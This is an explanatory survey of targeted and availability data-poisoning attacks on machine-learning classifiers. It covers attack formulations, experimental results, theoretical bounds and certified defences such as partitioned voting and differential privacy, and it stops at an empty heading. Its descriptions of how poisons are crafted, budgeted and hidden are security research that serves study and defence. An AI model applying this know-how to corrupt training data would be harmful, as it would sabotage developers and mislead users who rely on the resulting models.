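# Targeted data poisoning: changing chosen predictions, gaining control of a model, and where NIST classifies these attacks

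## What poisoning is, and how targeted and availability attacks differ

Data poisoning is an attack in which someone adds or alters training examples to change how the trained machine-learning model behaves. The added or altered examples are called poisons. Many developers routinely train models on data that strangers can supply. Spam filters learn from the mail people send, malware detectors learn from files anyone can submit, and large image and language models learn from pages scraped off the web.

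*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, when researchers misled a system that generated signatures for computer worms. Two years later, another group wrote spam containing long runs of words from ordinary mail, and a spam filter trained on it began to reject legitimate messages. Both attacks were availability poisoning, which degrades a model's overall performance until it is unusable.

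In targeted poisoning, the attacker wants to change the model's predictions on only a few inputs chosen in advance, without altering those inputs or the model's other predictions. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025) gives the example of a loan applicant who poisons a lender's training data so that the model approves their application.

### Training, and where the attacker gets in

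A supervised model is a function $f$ with adjustable numbers, its parameters $w$. The developer has $n$ training examples, each made up of an input $x_i$ and a label $y_i$, and picks a loss function $\ell$ that is large when the model's output is far from the label and small when it is close. Training is a search for the parameters that make the average loss as small as possible:

$$w^{*} \in \arg\min_{w}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i; w),\, y_i\big)$$

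A classifier picks its answer from a fixed list, such as spam or not spam, or one of ten digits. A regressor gives a number on a continuous scale, such as a price or a dose. The developer may train a model from scratch, starting with random parameters, or fine-tune one already trained on other data by adjusting all or part of it on a smaller set. The choice matters to an attacker because it changes how many other examples the model learns from alongside the poisoned ones. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attacked image classifiers trained in each way. One was trained from scratch on 50,000 photographs, and the other had only its last layer trained, on 2,500. One per cent of the training data is 500 images in the first case and 25 in the second.

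A poison counts toward the average in the same way as any other example, regardless of who supplied it, and the parameters shift to accommodate it. How far they shift depends partly on the poison budget, meaning the number or share of training examples the attacker controls and how far each may be altered. Researchers calculate the share in two ways. Xu and colleagues divide the number of poisons by the size of the whole training set. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, divide it by the number of clean examples alone, so a budget of 100% means one poison for each clean example, or half of the final set. The two figures hardly differ when the budget is a few per cent.

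Attackers also differ in whether they can alter existing examples or only add new ones, and in whether they control the labels. Altering examples the developer already holds usually requires a break-in, so Lu and colleagues treat it as the less realistic case. An attacker who controls labels can flip them, attaching a wrong label to an ordinary input. In a clean-label attack, the attacker cannot choose the labels, so every poisoned example carries the label a normal labeller would give it, and any harm has to come from changes to the input. Vassilev and colleagues give the example of malware detection, where anyone may submit a file to a threat-intelligence platform but antivirus signatures supply the label.

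Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including the training data, the model's architecture and the training settings. A black-box attacker knows almost nothing about it and can at most send it inputs and read the outputs. A gray-box attacker falls in between, for instance knowing the architecture but not the parameters. Attackers who do not know the victim's model can train a surrogate model, craft poisons against it, and hope that they also work on the victim's model. Most of the experiments described below are white-box, so they measure what a very well-informed attacker could do. An attacker who knows less would usually do worse.

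### Two objectives, one structure

In every data-poisoning attack, the attacker chooses the poisons first, and the victim then unknowingly trains on them. Their effect is known only after training. Economists call this a Stackelberg game, after a market model in which one firm commits before the other responds. In optimisation it is a two-level, or bilevel, problem, because one minimisation is nested inside another.

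Write $D$ for the clean data, $P$ for the poisons and $L$ for the average loss over a set of examples. The inner level is ordinary training, and it is the same whatever the attacker wants:

$$w^{*}(P) \in \arg\min_{w}\; L(D \cup P,\, w)$$

The outer level holds the attacker's goal:

$$\text{Availability:}\quad \max_{P}\; L\big(V,\, w^{*}(P)\big)$$

$$\text{Targeted:}\quad \min_{P}\; \ell\big(f(x_t;\, w^{*}(P)),\, y_p\big)$$

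In the availability objective, $V$ is a validation set, a sample that represents all the inputs the model will receive, and the attacker wants the average loss over it to be as high as possible. In the targeted objective, $x_t$ is the one input whose prediction the attacker wants to change, and $y_p$ is the wrong answer the attacker wants the model to give. Here the attacker lowers the loss for $y_p$ on $x_t$ to make the model more likely to predict $y_p$. This version comes from Xu and colleagues, who don't count a different wrong answer as a success.

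They also require that all other predictions stay intact, but the formula has no term for this. Poisons that wrecked the whole model would still satisfy the formula if the model produced $y_p$ on the target. Constraints outside the formula have to rule out such poisons, chiefly a small budget and tight limits on how far each poison may differ from a normal example.

Both problems are hard because the poisons affect the outer quantity only through training. To improve a poison step by step, the attacker needs to know how a small change to the poison would change the trained parameters. For a neural network, there is no known way to calculate this exactly without a lot of computation. Much of the difference between attacks in the literature is in how they estimate this effect or avoid needing it.

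Two other attacks resemble targeted poisoning. Evasion alters the model's input after training and leaves the training data unchanged. Backdoor poisoning makes the model give the attacker's answer on any input that contains a trigger, a pattern the attacker adds at deployment, so the attacker needs access to those inputs as well as to the training data. The meaning of "targeted" varies between papers, which can mislead readers. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) classifies backdoors as targeted threats, and other authors call an attack targeted when it affects one whole class. NIST uses the term more narrowly and excludes attacks that rely on triggers.

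### A worked example with three neighbours

The arithmetic of the two objectives is easiest to see in a 3-nearest-neighbour classifier, which barely trains. It stores its training examples and gives each new input the majority label of the three stored examples closest to it.

Suppose a lender uses a three-nearest-neighbour classifier to label loan applications "approve" or "refuse", and it labels 950 of 1,000 test applications correctly. The attacker targets one of those 950, an application that should be refused and whose three nearest neighbours are all labelled "refuse". The attacker adds two invented applications to the training data, both almost identical to the target and labelled "approve". These become the target's two nearest neighbours, and only one of the original three remains among the nearest three, so the vote is two to one for approval. If the invented applications are not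 among the three nearest neighbours of any other test application, accuracy falls from 95.0% to 94.9%.

The attacker could also use the same method to make the classifier useless. Lowering its accuracy to 50%, which is no better than a coin toss when half the applications deserve approval, would mean turning 450 correct answers into wrong ones. At two poisons per answer, the attacker would need 900 poisons, provided that none lies near a second test point.

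The proviso matters because where inputs crowd together, one pair of poisons can flip several predictions at once, so the attacker needs fewer poisons. In many classifiers, an example also affects predictions on inputs far from it. A linear classifier draws a single boundary through the whole space of inputs, so an example that tilts the boundary in one place moves it elsewhere too. That can help either kind of attacker. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* reports a targeted case that, like the toy example, took only two poisons. After the labels of two training images were changed from 0 to 4, a linear classifier could read a chosen test image of a 0 as a 4. The paper counts the fewest label changes that let some classifier in the given family produce the desired answer. This may understate how many changes an attacker needs, since the victim's own training might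 settle on a different classifier in the family.

### What availability attacks have achieved

A shared boundary can help an availability attacker a great deal. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012) showed this on a classifier that separates two classes with the widest margin it can find. The boundary's position depends only on some of the training examples, mostly those close to it, and shifts smoothly as those examples move. This allowed Biggio and colleagues to derive an exact formula for how the trained model responds to a small change in a poisoned example, at least while the same examples determine the boundary.

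The attack by Biggio and colleagues begins with a copy of an ordinary example with its label flipped. The attacker finds the small change to the copy that would most increase the loss on a validation set, makes it, refits the classifier and repeats until the loss stops rising. Biggio and colleagues tested the attack on three pairs of handwritten digits (7 against 1, 9 against 8, and 4 against 0) from MNIST, a standard collection of digit images. Each classifier had 100 training images. In the example runs, a single poisoned image raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. The test sets held about 2,000 images of each digit, so that one image caused roughly 400 or more new errors. The mislabelled copy did much less damage before the attacker refined it. The changes are visible in the finished images. In one, for instance, the lower stroke of a 7 has straightened until the digit resembles a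 1.

These numbers come from very small training sets, and the attacker knew the training data, an assumption that Biggio and colleagues call generally unrealistic. When they added more poisons and averaged over many runs, the error rose steadily with the share of poisons but varied widely between runs. Ten years later, Lu and colleagues repeated an attack of this type on 1s and 7s, holding the budget at 3% while they enlarged the training set. The damage shrank as the set grew, even though the number of poisons also grew.

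They then turned to neural networks and full-sized data sets. Their attack, total gradient descent ascent, uses second derivatives of the loss to estimate how the victim's parameters will respond to the poisons, and trains an auxiliary network that produces all the poisons at once. The attacker doesn't change the labels. With a budget of 3%, they added about 1,260 poisons to 42,000 clean digits, or 1,050 to 35,000 clean photographs from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour pictures in ten classes. The table gives the loss of accuracy in percentage points and includes results from a stronger attack that the same group published a year later.

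| Classifier and data | Accuracy when clean | Label flips, 3% (Lu and colleagues, 2022) | Total gradient descent ascent, 3% (2022) | Gradient Canceling, 3% (Lu and colleagues, 2023) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, MNIST | 92.35% | 1.52 | 2.79 | about 23 |
| Three-layer network, MNIST | 98.04% | 0.05 | 1.50 | 6.10 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 99.13% | 0.01 | 1.11 | 9.55 |
| Convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 69.44% | 0.45 | 4.29 | no result |
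| ResNet-18 (18 layers), CIFAR-10 | 94.95% | 0.16 | 5.54 | 13.73 |

Small amounts of crude poison had almost no effect on the networks in the 2022 experiments. Adding examples with flipped labels, equal to 3% of the clean data, lowered the accuracy of the two MNIST networks by 0.05 percentage points or less. When Lu and colleagues added one flipped label for each clean example, accuracy fell by only 0.1 and 0.07 points. More elaborate methods from earlier papers did little better. One simplifies the problem by giving attacker and victim the same loss function, so the attacker looks for poisons that the model will fit badly. Such poisons need not hurt the model on other data, and the accuracy of the convolutional network on MNIST rose by 0.42 points. Another method, which crafts poisons one at a time, ran for 2,153 hours against the same network and lowered its accuracy by 0.09 points.

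Even the best attack of 2022 had a modest effect. On test sets of 10,000 images each, 1,260 poisons caused 111 additional errors in the convolutional network on MNIST, and 1,050 caused 554 in ResNet-18, which is less than one new error per poison in both cases. Lu and colleagues list this as a limitation of their work. They would like a given share of poisons to reduce accuracy by far more than that share, as it can in simpler statistical settings.

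Had the attackers simply not optimised hard enough, or is there a limit on what poisons can do? Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, found some of both. They start from the other end. First they overwrite the parameters of a clean model directly, within a set distance, to get a bad parameter vector $w$. Then they look for poisons that would make training settle at $w$. Training settles where the gradient of the loss (its slope in each parameter) is zero, so the poisons have to cancel the gradient of the clean data at that point:

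$$g(D; w) + \varepsilon\, g(P; w) = 0$$

Here $g$ is the average gradient over a set of examples and $\varepsilon$ is the number of poisons per clean example. Gradient Canceling is an attack that solves this approximately, and its results are in the last column of the table. At the same 3%, it did more than twice as much damage as its predecessor on ResNet-18 and more than eight times as much on logistic regression.

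The limit comes from the shape of the loss function. Take logistic regression with two classes, and suppose that $w$ gets many clean examples wrong. Those examples pull training away from $w$, since shrinking the parameters would lower their loss. Poisons that $w$ gets right pull the other way. But the logistic loss flattens out once an example sits well inside the correct side of the boundary, and so the counter-pull of one poison, measured along $w$, never exceeds about 0.28, wherever in the space of inputs the attacker puts it. If the clean data pull with an average strength $c > 0$ along $w$, training can reach $w$ only when

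$$\varepsilon \;\geq\; \frac{c}{0.28}$$

Below that threshold, no set of poisons will work. Least-squares regression with squared loss has no such threshold, so any positive budget is enough. For the bad parameter vectors in the experiments, the estimated thresholds were between 0.98 and 2.48 poisons per clean example, more than any outsider could supply to a large data set. Those estimates use the two-class formula because Lu and colleagues found that it predicted their results better. The bound they prove for ten classes is about four times lower. For neural networks, meeting that bound is necessary but not sufficient, so a budget above it does not guarantee that the attack will succeed.

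The threshold applies to one parameter vector at a time and does not limit the damage from poisoning in general. At a poisoning rate of 3%, far below the estimated threshold for its target parameters, Gradient Canceling still lowered ResNet-18's accuracy by 13.73 percentage points. The attack did not reach those parameters, but the resulting model still performed poorly.

The larger accuracy losses depend on two conditions. First, the poisons in the MNIST experiments could contain pixel values outside the range of real images. When Lu and colleagues clipped them to that range, the accuracy loss fell from about 23 points to 11.28 for logistic regression and from 9.55 to 5.87 for the convolutional network. An attacker would have to clip them if the developer rejected images with impossible pixel values. Second, the attacker in these experiments has the clean training data and knows the victim's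 architecture. The 2022 experiments give some idea of what happens when the attacker doesn't know the architecture. Poisons crafted on logistic regression lowered the convolutional network's accuracy by only 0.27 points, compared with 1.11 for poisons crafted on the convolutional network itself. Poisons crafted on the convolutional network lowered logistic regression's accuracy by 3.22 points, slightly more than poisons crafted on logistic regression did. This evidence, from three models and one data set, suggests that an attacker who has to guess the architecture would do better to guess a more complex model.

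Some availability attacks have much larger effects because they aren't limited to altering a small share of the training data. *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (2022), an overview of the field, notes that some stealthier and more efficient attacks work only when the attacker controls the entire training set. These attacks have mainly been used for defense. People who don't want anyone to train on their pictures can alter all of them before release so that a model learns little from them.

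### Budget, visibility and the need for a target

A targeted attack changes little, and in the nearest-neighbour example it took only two poisons, against 900 for the availability attack. Targeted attacks on neural networks have used many more. Xu and colleagues ran 900 targeted attacks on ResNet-18 with CIFAR-10, pairing 100 test photographs of aeroplanes with each of the nine wrong classes, and repeated every attack eight times. Their budget was 1% of the training data, or 500 images, with correct labels and changes too small for a person to notice. On average, 78.94% of the attempts made the model give the attacker's answer. Each success therefore used 500 poisons to change one prediction, while Lu and colleagues' availability attack on the same architecture and data set caused 554 additional errors with 1,050 poisons. The availability attack caused far more errors per poison, but the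 comparison is rough because the experimenters chose both budgets and neither is a measured minimum.

A targeted attack lets the attacker choose which prediction changes and what it changes to. The availability attack lowered ResNet-18's accuracy by 5.54 percentage points, or about one test image in eighteen. An attacker who needed the model to misclassify one particular image would be unlikely to succeed with those poisons, and could not choose which wrong label the model gave.

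Targeted attacks are also harder to detect. Developers routinely measure accuracy on held-out data, and Vassilev and colleagues observe that availability attacks usually show up there because they do so much harm. An availability attack that doesn't noticeably lower accuracy has more or less failed. *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* notes that when training is outsourced, the customer tests the finished model before accepting it. Most availability attacks would fail that test, so researchers have designed them for cases where the victim does the training. By contrast, a targeted attack that changes one prediction among 10,000 test images moves accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points, which is less than the difference one would expect between two training runs without poisoned data.

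Even an attack on a whole class can leave overall accuracy almost unchanged if the class is rare. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) describes a classifier of vehicle sounds in which trucks made up about 3% of the examples. After 48 training examples were relabelled from "truck" to "car", the model classed 95.7% of trucks as cars, but overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%. Those 48 examples were 0.5% of the total and about a sixth of the trucks. The paper shows that misclassifying every member of a class that makes up a share $\beta$ of the data can lower overall accuracy by at most $\beta$, provided the test data have the same mix of classes and the poisons do no harm to the other classes. With four times as many labels flipped, accuracy fell to 86.4%, still within this bound. This is not targeted poisoning in NIST's sense, because the attack affects trucks in general rather than a few chosen ones.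 Measuring accuracy for each class would have revealed the damage, but that check would not reveal an attack on a single input.

This concealment requires the attacker to know the target beforehand. A targeted attacker has to design the poisons around one specific input, which must then reach the model in the form the attacker foresaw, whereas an availability attacker can work from any sample that resembles the model's future inputs. A loan applicant is well placed to control the input because applicants write their own applications. Someone who wants a camera to misidentify a particular face in a crowd has much less control, because the light, angle and expression will differ from those in any photograph the attacker had.

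## What can be proved about changing one prediction

Ordinary learning theory assumes that the training data and the test input are independent draws from the same source. Targeted poisoning breaks that assumption because the attacker chooses the poisons knowing the test input. In *Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning*, Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody (2021) set out rules that later proofs have largely kept. First, $n$ labelled training examples and one labelled test example are drawn. The attacker sees all of them, knows the learning algorithm, and may replace up to $b$ training examples with anything. The attacker wins if the model trained on the resulting data mislabels the test input.

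The proofs concern the share of test inputs on which an attacker could succeed by choosing a new set of poisons for each input. A single set may succeed on a much smaller share, because poisons that work for one target may be useless for another. The proofs also assume that the attacker has unlimited computing power and that the poisons don't have to look plausible. These assumptions make the guarantees strong, but they make the impossibility results pessimistic, because a proof that a successful attack exists may give no practical way of finding it.

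### When poisons are a vanishing share of the data

A class of models, such as all straight-line boundaries, is learnable in the standard sense if some algorithm's error shrinks towards zero as the training set grows, whatever the distribution of the data. Gao and colleagues assume that at least one model in the class makes no errors. Their main theorem is that every learnable class stays learnable under targeted poisoning, provided $b$ grows more slowly than $n$. This covers an attacker who can replace $\sqrt{n}$ examples, but not one who can replace 1% of the training set, whatever its size.

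One way to prove a result of this kind is to use an algorithm that trains on only a random sample of $\sqrt{n/b}$ examples. With a million examples and 100 poisons, the sample has 100 examples, and the chance that it contains any poison is at most 1%. This works only if the attacker can't predict the random choice. If the attacker can, Gao and colleagues instead split the data into about $\sqrt{nb}$ parts, train a model on each and take a majority vote. The same data would give 10,000 parts of 100 examples, and the 100 poisons could spoil at most 1% of the models. (The full proof needs somewhat more parts, to handle an attacker who reorders the data.) As $n$ grows, the parts get larger and the spoiled share gets smaller, so the error goes to zero. The drawback is that each model learns from only 100 of the million examples.

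The theorem fails once the attacker controls a fixed share of the data, however small. Gao and colleagues show this with linear classifiers and inputs on two parallel circles, one all positive and the other all negative. The attacker flips the labels on a short arc around the target and on the matching arc of the other circle. A tilted plane then fits every label, so the data look exactly like clean data in which the target has the opposite label. An algorithm that learns well from such clean data must therefore misclassify the target after the attack. The attacker can do the same around any other target, so nearly every input is vulnerable.

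An attacker who doesn't know the test input can do much less with the same number of poisoned examples. Gao and colleagues cite a 2002 result that an algorithm can then keep its error to roughly the poisoned share of the training data. With one poisoned example per thousand, that is an error of about 0.1%, which is tolerable for most purposes.

Gao and colleagues also analyzed a less contrived case than the circles, in which inputs are spread evenly over a sphere in $D$ dimensions. The critical share of poisons is then proportional to $1/\sqrt{D}$. In 10,000 dimensions, with enough data, they can guarantee about 99% of predictions against an attacker who replaces 0.002% of the examples. An attacker who flips 20% of the labels can defeat 99% of predictions, at least if the algorithm has to output a linear classifier. The theorems leave a wide gap between 0.002% and 20%.

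### Poisoned share times complexity

The impossibility result covers only algorithms whose error on clean data shrinks to zero. Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues (2022), in *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning*, found out how well an algorithm can do if it gives that up. Their answer depends on the poisoned share $\eta = b/n$ and on the VC dimension $d$, a standard measure of how complex a class of models is. It is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible combination. For straight lines in a plane it is three. If some model in the class is perfect, the smallest error $\varepsilon$ that an algorithm can guarantee satisfies

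$$\min\left(\frac{\eta d}{32},\ \frac{1}{100}\right) \;\leq\; \varepsilon \;\leq\; 42\,\eta d$$

The upper bound again comes from splitting and voting. The algorithm splits the data into about $7\eta n$ parts of at least $1/(7\eta)$ examples each and trains a model on each part, so the poisons affect no more than a sixth of the models. The attack can then succeed only if at least a sixth of the clean models are already wrong about the target. The probability of that is at most six times their average error, which a known algorithm keeps below $7\eta d$, so the attack succeeds with probability below $42\eta d$.

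The size of the parts depends on $\eta$ and not on $n$, so more data adds voters without making each one more accurate. Error on clean data therefore need not approach zero as $n$ grows, so the result doesn't contradict the one about the two circles. An algorithm that keeps gaining accuracy on clean data is open to attack. In experiments on real data, Gao and colleagues likewise saw that methods with high clean accuracy, such as convolutional networks, tended to be more vulnerable.

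For the lower bound, Hanneke and colleagues use rare inputs. Suppose that each of $d-1$ inputs has probability $\eta/2$. Such an input turns up about $\eta n/2$ times in the training set, and at least half the time the attacker can afford to relabel every copy. The class can label these inputs in any combination, so the other examples carry no information about this one, and the algorithm can do no better than guess. (Researchers have also proved an impossibility result for subpopulation attacks, which change predictions on a whole natural group of inputs.)

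The theorem establishes how the error scales but gives only loose bounds on its size. With one poison per thousand examples and a VC dimension of 10, the unavoidable error lies between 0.03% and 42%. A large neural network can have a VC dimension in the millions, and at that dimension the upper bound exceeds 100% with a single poison among 50,000 examples.

### Noisy labels help the attacker

Real labels are noisy, and often no model in the class is perfect. Suppose the label of a single input is decided by a fair coin toss, and the algorithm predicts the next toss from the majority of a million past ones. The number of heads usually falls within about a thousand of half a million, so an attacker who knows the next toss can push the majority to the wrong side by changing about 0.1% of the record. The prediction is then nearly always wrong, instead of wrong half the time. Hanneke and colleagues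 prove more generally that for any deterministic algorithm, there is a distribution on which the attacker can raise the algorithm's error to roughly twice that of the best model.

Algorithms that make random choices can do better. Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025), in *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning*, show that the best achievable error, over and above that of the best model in the class, is about $\sqrt{\eta d}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. For the coin, the algorithm can take the majority of only $1/\eta$ randomly chosen tosses. On average one of them is a poison, and overturning a majority among $k$ tosses usually takes around $\sqrt{k}$ changes. For larger classes, the algorithm picks a model at random and favours those with low training error:

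$$\Pr[\text{choose } h] \;\propto\; e^{-t\,L_S(h)}$$

Here $L_S(h)$ is the share of training examples that model $h$ gets wrong, and $t$ sets how strongly the choice favours accurate models. Changing a few examples shifts these probabilities only slightly. Chornomaz and colleagues also show, to their own surprise, that an algorithm can keep the same guarantee when the attacker sees its random numbers in advance. The data distribution is fixed before those numbers are drawn, so the attacker can't pick the worst distribution for them.

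The excess error grows roughly with the square root of $\eta d$, so even a small poisoned share can have a large effect. If $\eta d$ is 0.0001, its square root is 0.01, a hundred times larger. Collecting more data with the same poisoned share doesn't fix this, because for every algorithm there is a distribution on which the attacker can force an excess error of this order at infinitely many sample sizes. The constants are loose here too. The explicit upper bound, $36\sqrt{\eta d}\,\log(e/\eta d)$, is below 100% only when $\eta d$ is less than about four in a million.

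### Any number of correctly labelled poisons

*Robust learning under clean-label attack* (Blum, Hanneke and colleagues, 2021) proves both positive and negative results about learning when a clean-label attacker may add any number of examples, with any inputs.

A one-dimensional case shows why an attacker with an unlimited budget may still be able to cause few errors. Suppose the true rule labels every number above some cut-off positive, and the algorithm places its own cut-off between the largest negative example and the smallest positive one. Correctly labelled additions can only narrow that gap, so however many there are, the attacker can cause errors only on targets inside the original gap. On average, that gap contains at most about $2/n$ of the distribution.

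Richer model classes can give an attacker more ways to change a prediction. If every training example lies on a circle and is positive, a straight line can still separate the empty arc between any two neighbouring examples from the rest of the circle. Models that fit the data perfectly can therefore give different predictions for any new input on the circle, and adding correctly labelled examples may influence which of these models the algorithm picks.

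### The lethal dose conjecture

VC dimension describes a whole class of models, but within one class some predictions are much easier to learn than others. In *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), Wang, Levine and Feizi consider individual inputs. Suppose even the most data-efficient algorithm needs $k$ clean examples to predict an input's label accurately. They conjecture that on a training set of $n$ examples, no defence can protect that prediction against more than about $n/k$ poisons, up to a constant factor. With 50,000 training examples, this lethal dose is on the order of 500 poisons for a prediction that takes 100 examples to learn, and on the order of ten for one that takes 5,000.

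Splitting and voting comes close to this limit. A defender with the most data-efficient algorithm can split the data into $n/k$ parts, each just large enough to learn from, and the attacker then has to spoil about half of them. A separate proof is needed to show that no cleverer defence does much better. Suya, Zhang and colleagues, in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023), note that such proofs exist for two problems: instance memorization, where the algorithm has to learn each input's label separately, and bijection uncovering, where it has to recover a hidden one-to-one matching. In memorization, an input that makes up $1/k$ of the data takes about $k$ examples to appear once and appears about $n/k$ times in the full set, so roughly $n/k$ poisoned examples are enough to outvote the correct ones.

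Suya and colleagues also warn against applying the conjecture to availability attacks, because it would overstate the attacker's power. An availability attacker has to damage many predictions with one set of poisons, and the sets that work for different inputs may not work together.

### Certificates from votes

These results all concern whole distributions or idealised algorithms, but a model's owner may want to know about one prediction the model has just made. A certificate is a proof that no attack within a stated budget can change that prediction. Levine and Feizi's Deep Partition Aggregation, which inspired Gao and colleagues' voting proof, gets certificates by counting votes.

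The method first assigns each training example to one of $k$ parts using a hash function, a fixed formula that turns the example's content into a number. Each example's part depends only on its own content, so inserting a poisoned example doesn't move the others. The method then trains one model on each part and uses the models' most common prediction as its answer. Each poisoned example is in only one part, so it can change at most one model's prediction.

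Suppose 250 models classify a photograph, with 161 votes for "dog", 60 for "cat" and 29 for other classes. The attacker's best strategy is to switch votes from "dog" to "cat". Fifty inserted poisons can switch at most 50 votes, which would leave "dog" ahead by 111 to 110. A fifty-first could change the answer to "cat", so the prediction is certified against 50 insertions. Altering an existing example can affect two votes, because the altered version may hash to a different part, so the prediction is certified against only 25 alterations.

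The certificate holds regardless of what the poisons look like, how much the attacker knows, or whether the poisons are already in the data. If the attacker inserted at most 50 of the examples, the prediction is the same as it would have been without them. The certificate doesn't guarantee that the prediction is right, because 161 models trained on clean data can all be wrong about the same photograph.

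The main drawback is lower accuracy. If the training set has 50,000 examples, each of the 250 models learns from about 200. The algorithm that Hanneke and colleagues use has an expected error of at most $d/(n+1)$ on clean data, when some model in the class is perfect. For a VC dimension of 10, this bound rises from 0.02% on the full set to 5% on 200 examples. The real loss may be smaller because a vote is often more accurate than the individual models, but accuracy would drop sharply on a difficult task that needs thousands of examples. The system also has to run 250 models for every prediction.

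Using fewer parts gives better models but smaller certificates. Even a unanimous vote of 250 models can't certify more than about 125 insertions, or 0.25% of a 50,000-example set. Xu and colleagues used 500 poisons in their attacks on ResNet-18, well beyond that limit. According to Suya and colleagues, researchers have used the lethal dose conjecture to improve these certificates. The conjecture implies that a defender should look for models that learn from fewer examples, because the same data can then train more voting models.

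### Certificates from privacy

Differential privacy gives a different kind of guarantee. It was designed to stop a model from revealing whether any one person's data were in the training set, and it does this by adding randomness to training. An algorithm $A$ is $\epsilon$-differentially private if, for any two training sets $S$ and $S'$ that differ in one example and for any set of outcomes $O$,

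$$\Pr[A(S') \in O] \;\leq\; e^{\epsilon}\,\Pr[A(S) \in O]$$

Ma, Zhu and Hsu applied this to poisoning in 2019. Each poison can multiply the chance of the attacker's outcome by at most $e^{\epsilon}$, so $b$ poisons can multiply it by at most $e^{b\epsilon}$. With $\epsilon = 0.1$ and 10 poisons, the factor is about 2.72, so a 1% chance rises to at most about 2.7%. With 20 poisons the limit is 7.4%, and with 47 it exceeds 100%, so the bound is useless. A vote certificate rules out any change up to a fixed number of poisons, whereas this bound weakens with each one. It also limits only the probability over the algorithm's random choices, so an unlucky training run can still give the attacker's answer.

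The proof by Chornomaz and colleagues chooses a model at random, using a standard tool of differential privacy that also limits how much the protection can raise training error. Changing one of $n$ examples changes each model's training error by at most $1/n$, which makes the choice private with $\epsilon = 2t/n$. On average, the chosen model's training error exceeds the best available by at most $(\log m)/t$, where $m$ is the number of candidate models. With 10,000 examples and 1,000 candidates, $\epsilon = 0.1$ means $t = 500$ and an average excess error of at most 1.4 percentage points. With the same $\epsilon$ and only 1,000 examples, the limit rises to 13.8 points. Neural networks have far more than 1,000 possible settings, so this calculation doesn't apply directly to them.

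### Counting label changes in linear classifiers

For simple models, one can try to calculate how many poisoned examples an attack on a particular data set would need. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* considers an attacker who can change labels but not inputs, and who doesn't know how the victim trains the model. It defines robustness as the fewest labels the attacker must change for some linear classifier to fit every training label and give the prediction the attacker wants for the target.

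The paper proves that deciding whether this number falls below a given threshold is NP-complete, so no known algorithm can calculate the number quickly for every data set. The proof starts from a classic hard problem called vertex cover, which is to find the smallest set of points in a network that touches every link. Each point becomes a negative training example and each link a positive one, arranged so that the smallest set of label changes that achieves the attacker's goal also gives a smallest cover.

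The paper therefore computes a lower and an upper bound on the number. For the lower bound, its tool splits the training set into small parts, finds the exact minimum for each part and adds up the minimums. Any classifier that gives the desired answer has to contradict at least the minimum number of labels in every part, so the sum can't exceed the true number. For the upper bound, the tool adds more copies of the target than there are training examples, all with the desired label, and trains a classifier on the enlarged set. Changing the original labels that this classifier gets wrong would meet the definition. The paper also reports how often a classifier retrained with those changes gave the desired answer. The table shows averages over all the test points for six of the paper's 15 data sets.

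| Data set | Training examples | Lower bound | Upper bound | Upper bound as share of labels | Success after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (0 or 4) | 1,404 | 0.03 | 10.79 | 0.8% | 17% |
| Essay scoring (BERT features) | 11,678 | 0.00 | 350.85 | 3.0% | 22% |
| Census income | 80,136 | 87.19 | 2,542.06 | 3.2% | 33% |
| Fashion-MNIST (pullover or shirt) | 10,800 | 0.01 | 1,389.91 | 12.9% | 98% |
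| Emo (BERT features) | 11,678 | 560.45 | 2,153.26 | 18.4% | 97% |
| Loan prediction | 11,200 | 111.21 | 3,548.16 | 31.7% | 93% |

The bounds are usually far apart, and on 11 of the 15 data sets the average lower bound is below one label. The lower bound is still useful for some test points. On the census data its median is zero, but it is above 500 for 5% of test points.

The label changes behind the small upper bounds mostly failed as attacks, because training produced a different classifier from the one the tool had found. On the digits, where changing two labels was enough in the best-known example, retraining gave the desired answer only 17% of the time. The success rate was at least 93% on eight of the 15 data sets, and on each of those the tool had changed at least 12.9% of the labels. On the other seven, it had changed at most 11.1% of the labels, and between 17% and 61% of the attempts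 succeeded.

The definition can also overstate how many changes an attacker needs. It requires a classifier that fits every label, so on noisy data the count includes labels that no linear classifier could have fitted before the attack. Ordinary training tolerates such errors, so an attacker may need fewer changes than the lower bound. The paper's comparison with IP-Relabel, an earlier method that uses knowledge of the victim's model, suggests that this happens. On the Emo data, IP-Relabel found a set of changes for 77% of the targets, averaging 232 labels, and its success rate after retraining was 40%. The average lower bound over all targets was 560 labels.

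## Experiments that change the prediction on one chosen example

An attacker who controls labels can add copies of the target with the desired label to the training set, as the tool in *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* does to get its upper bounds. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) points out that one copy may be enough against a neural network. Such networks tend to fit every training example, and a network that fits the mislabelled copy will give the target the same label.

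This attack needs a wrong label, which a reviewer who looks at the copy will notice, and many attackers can't choose labels at all. Researchers therefore turned to clean-label attacks. *SAGE* (2026), which proposes a way of cleaning poisoned training data, calls these attacks stealthier because they survive inspections that would expose a flipped label. Outsiders can also carry them out by putting altered pictures on the web and waiting for a scraper to collect them. Shafahi and colleagues imagine a retailer who wants a spam filter to block a competitor's message, and who poisons the filter's training data by emailing people at the organisation that runs it.

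An attacker who doesn't control the labels has to use correctly labelled examples to get the same effect as one mislabelled copy of the chosen example. The attacks below differ mainly in how they do this.

### Influence functions

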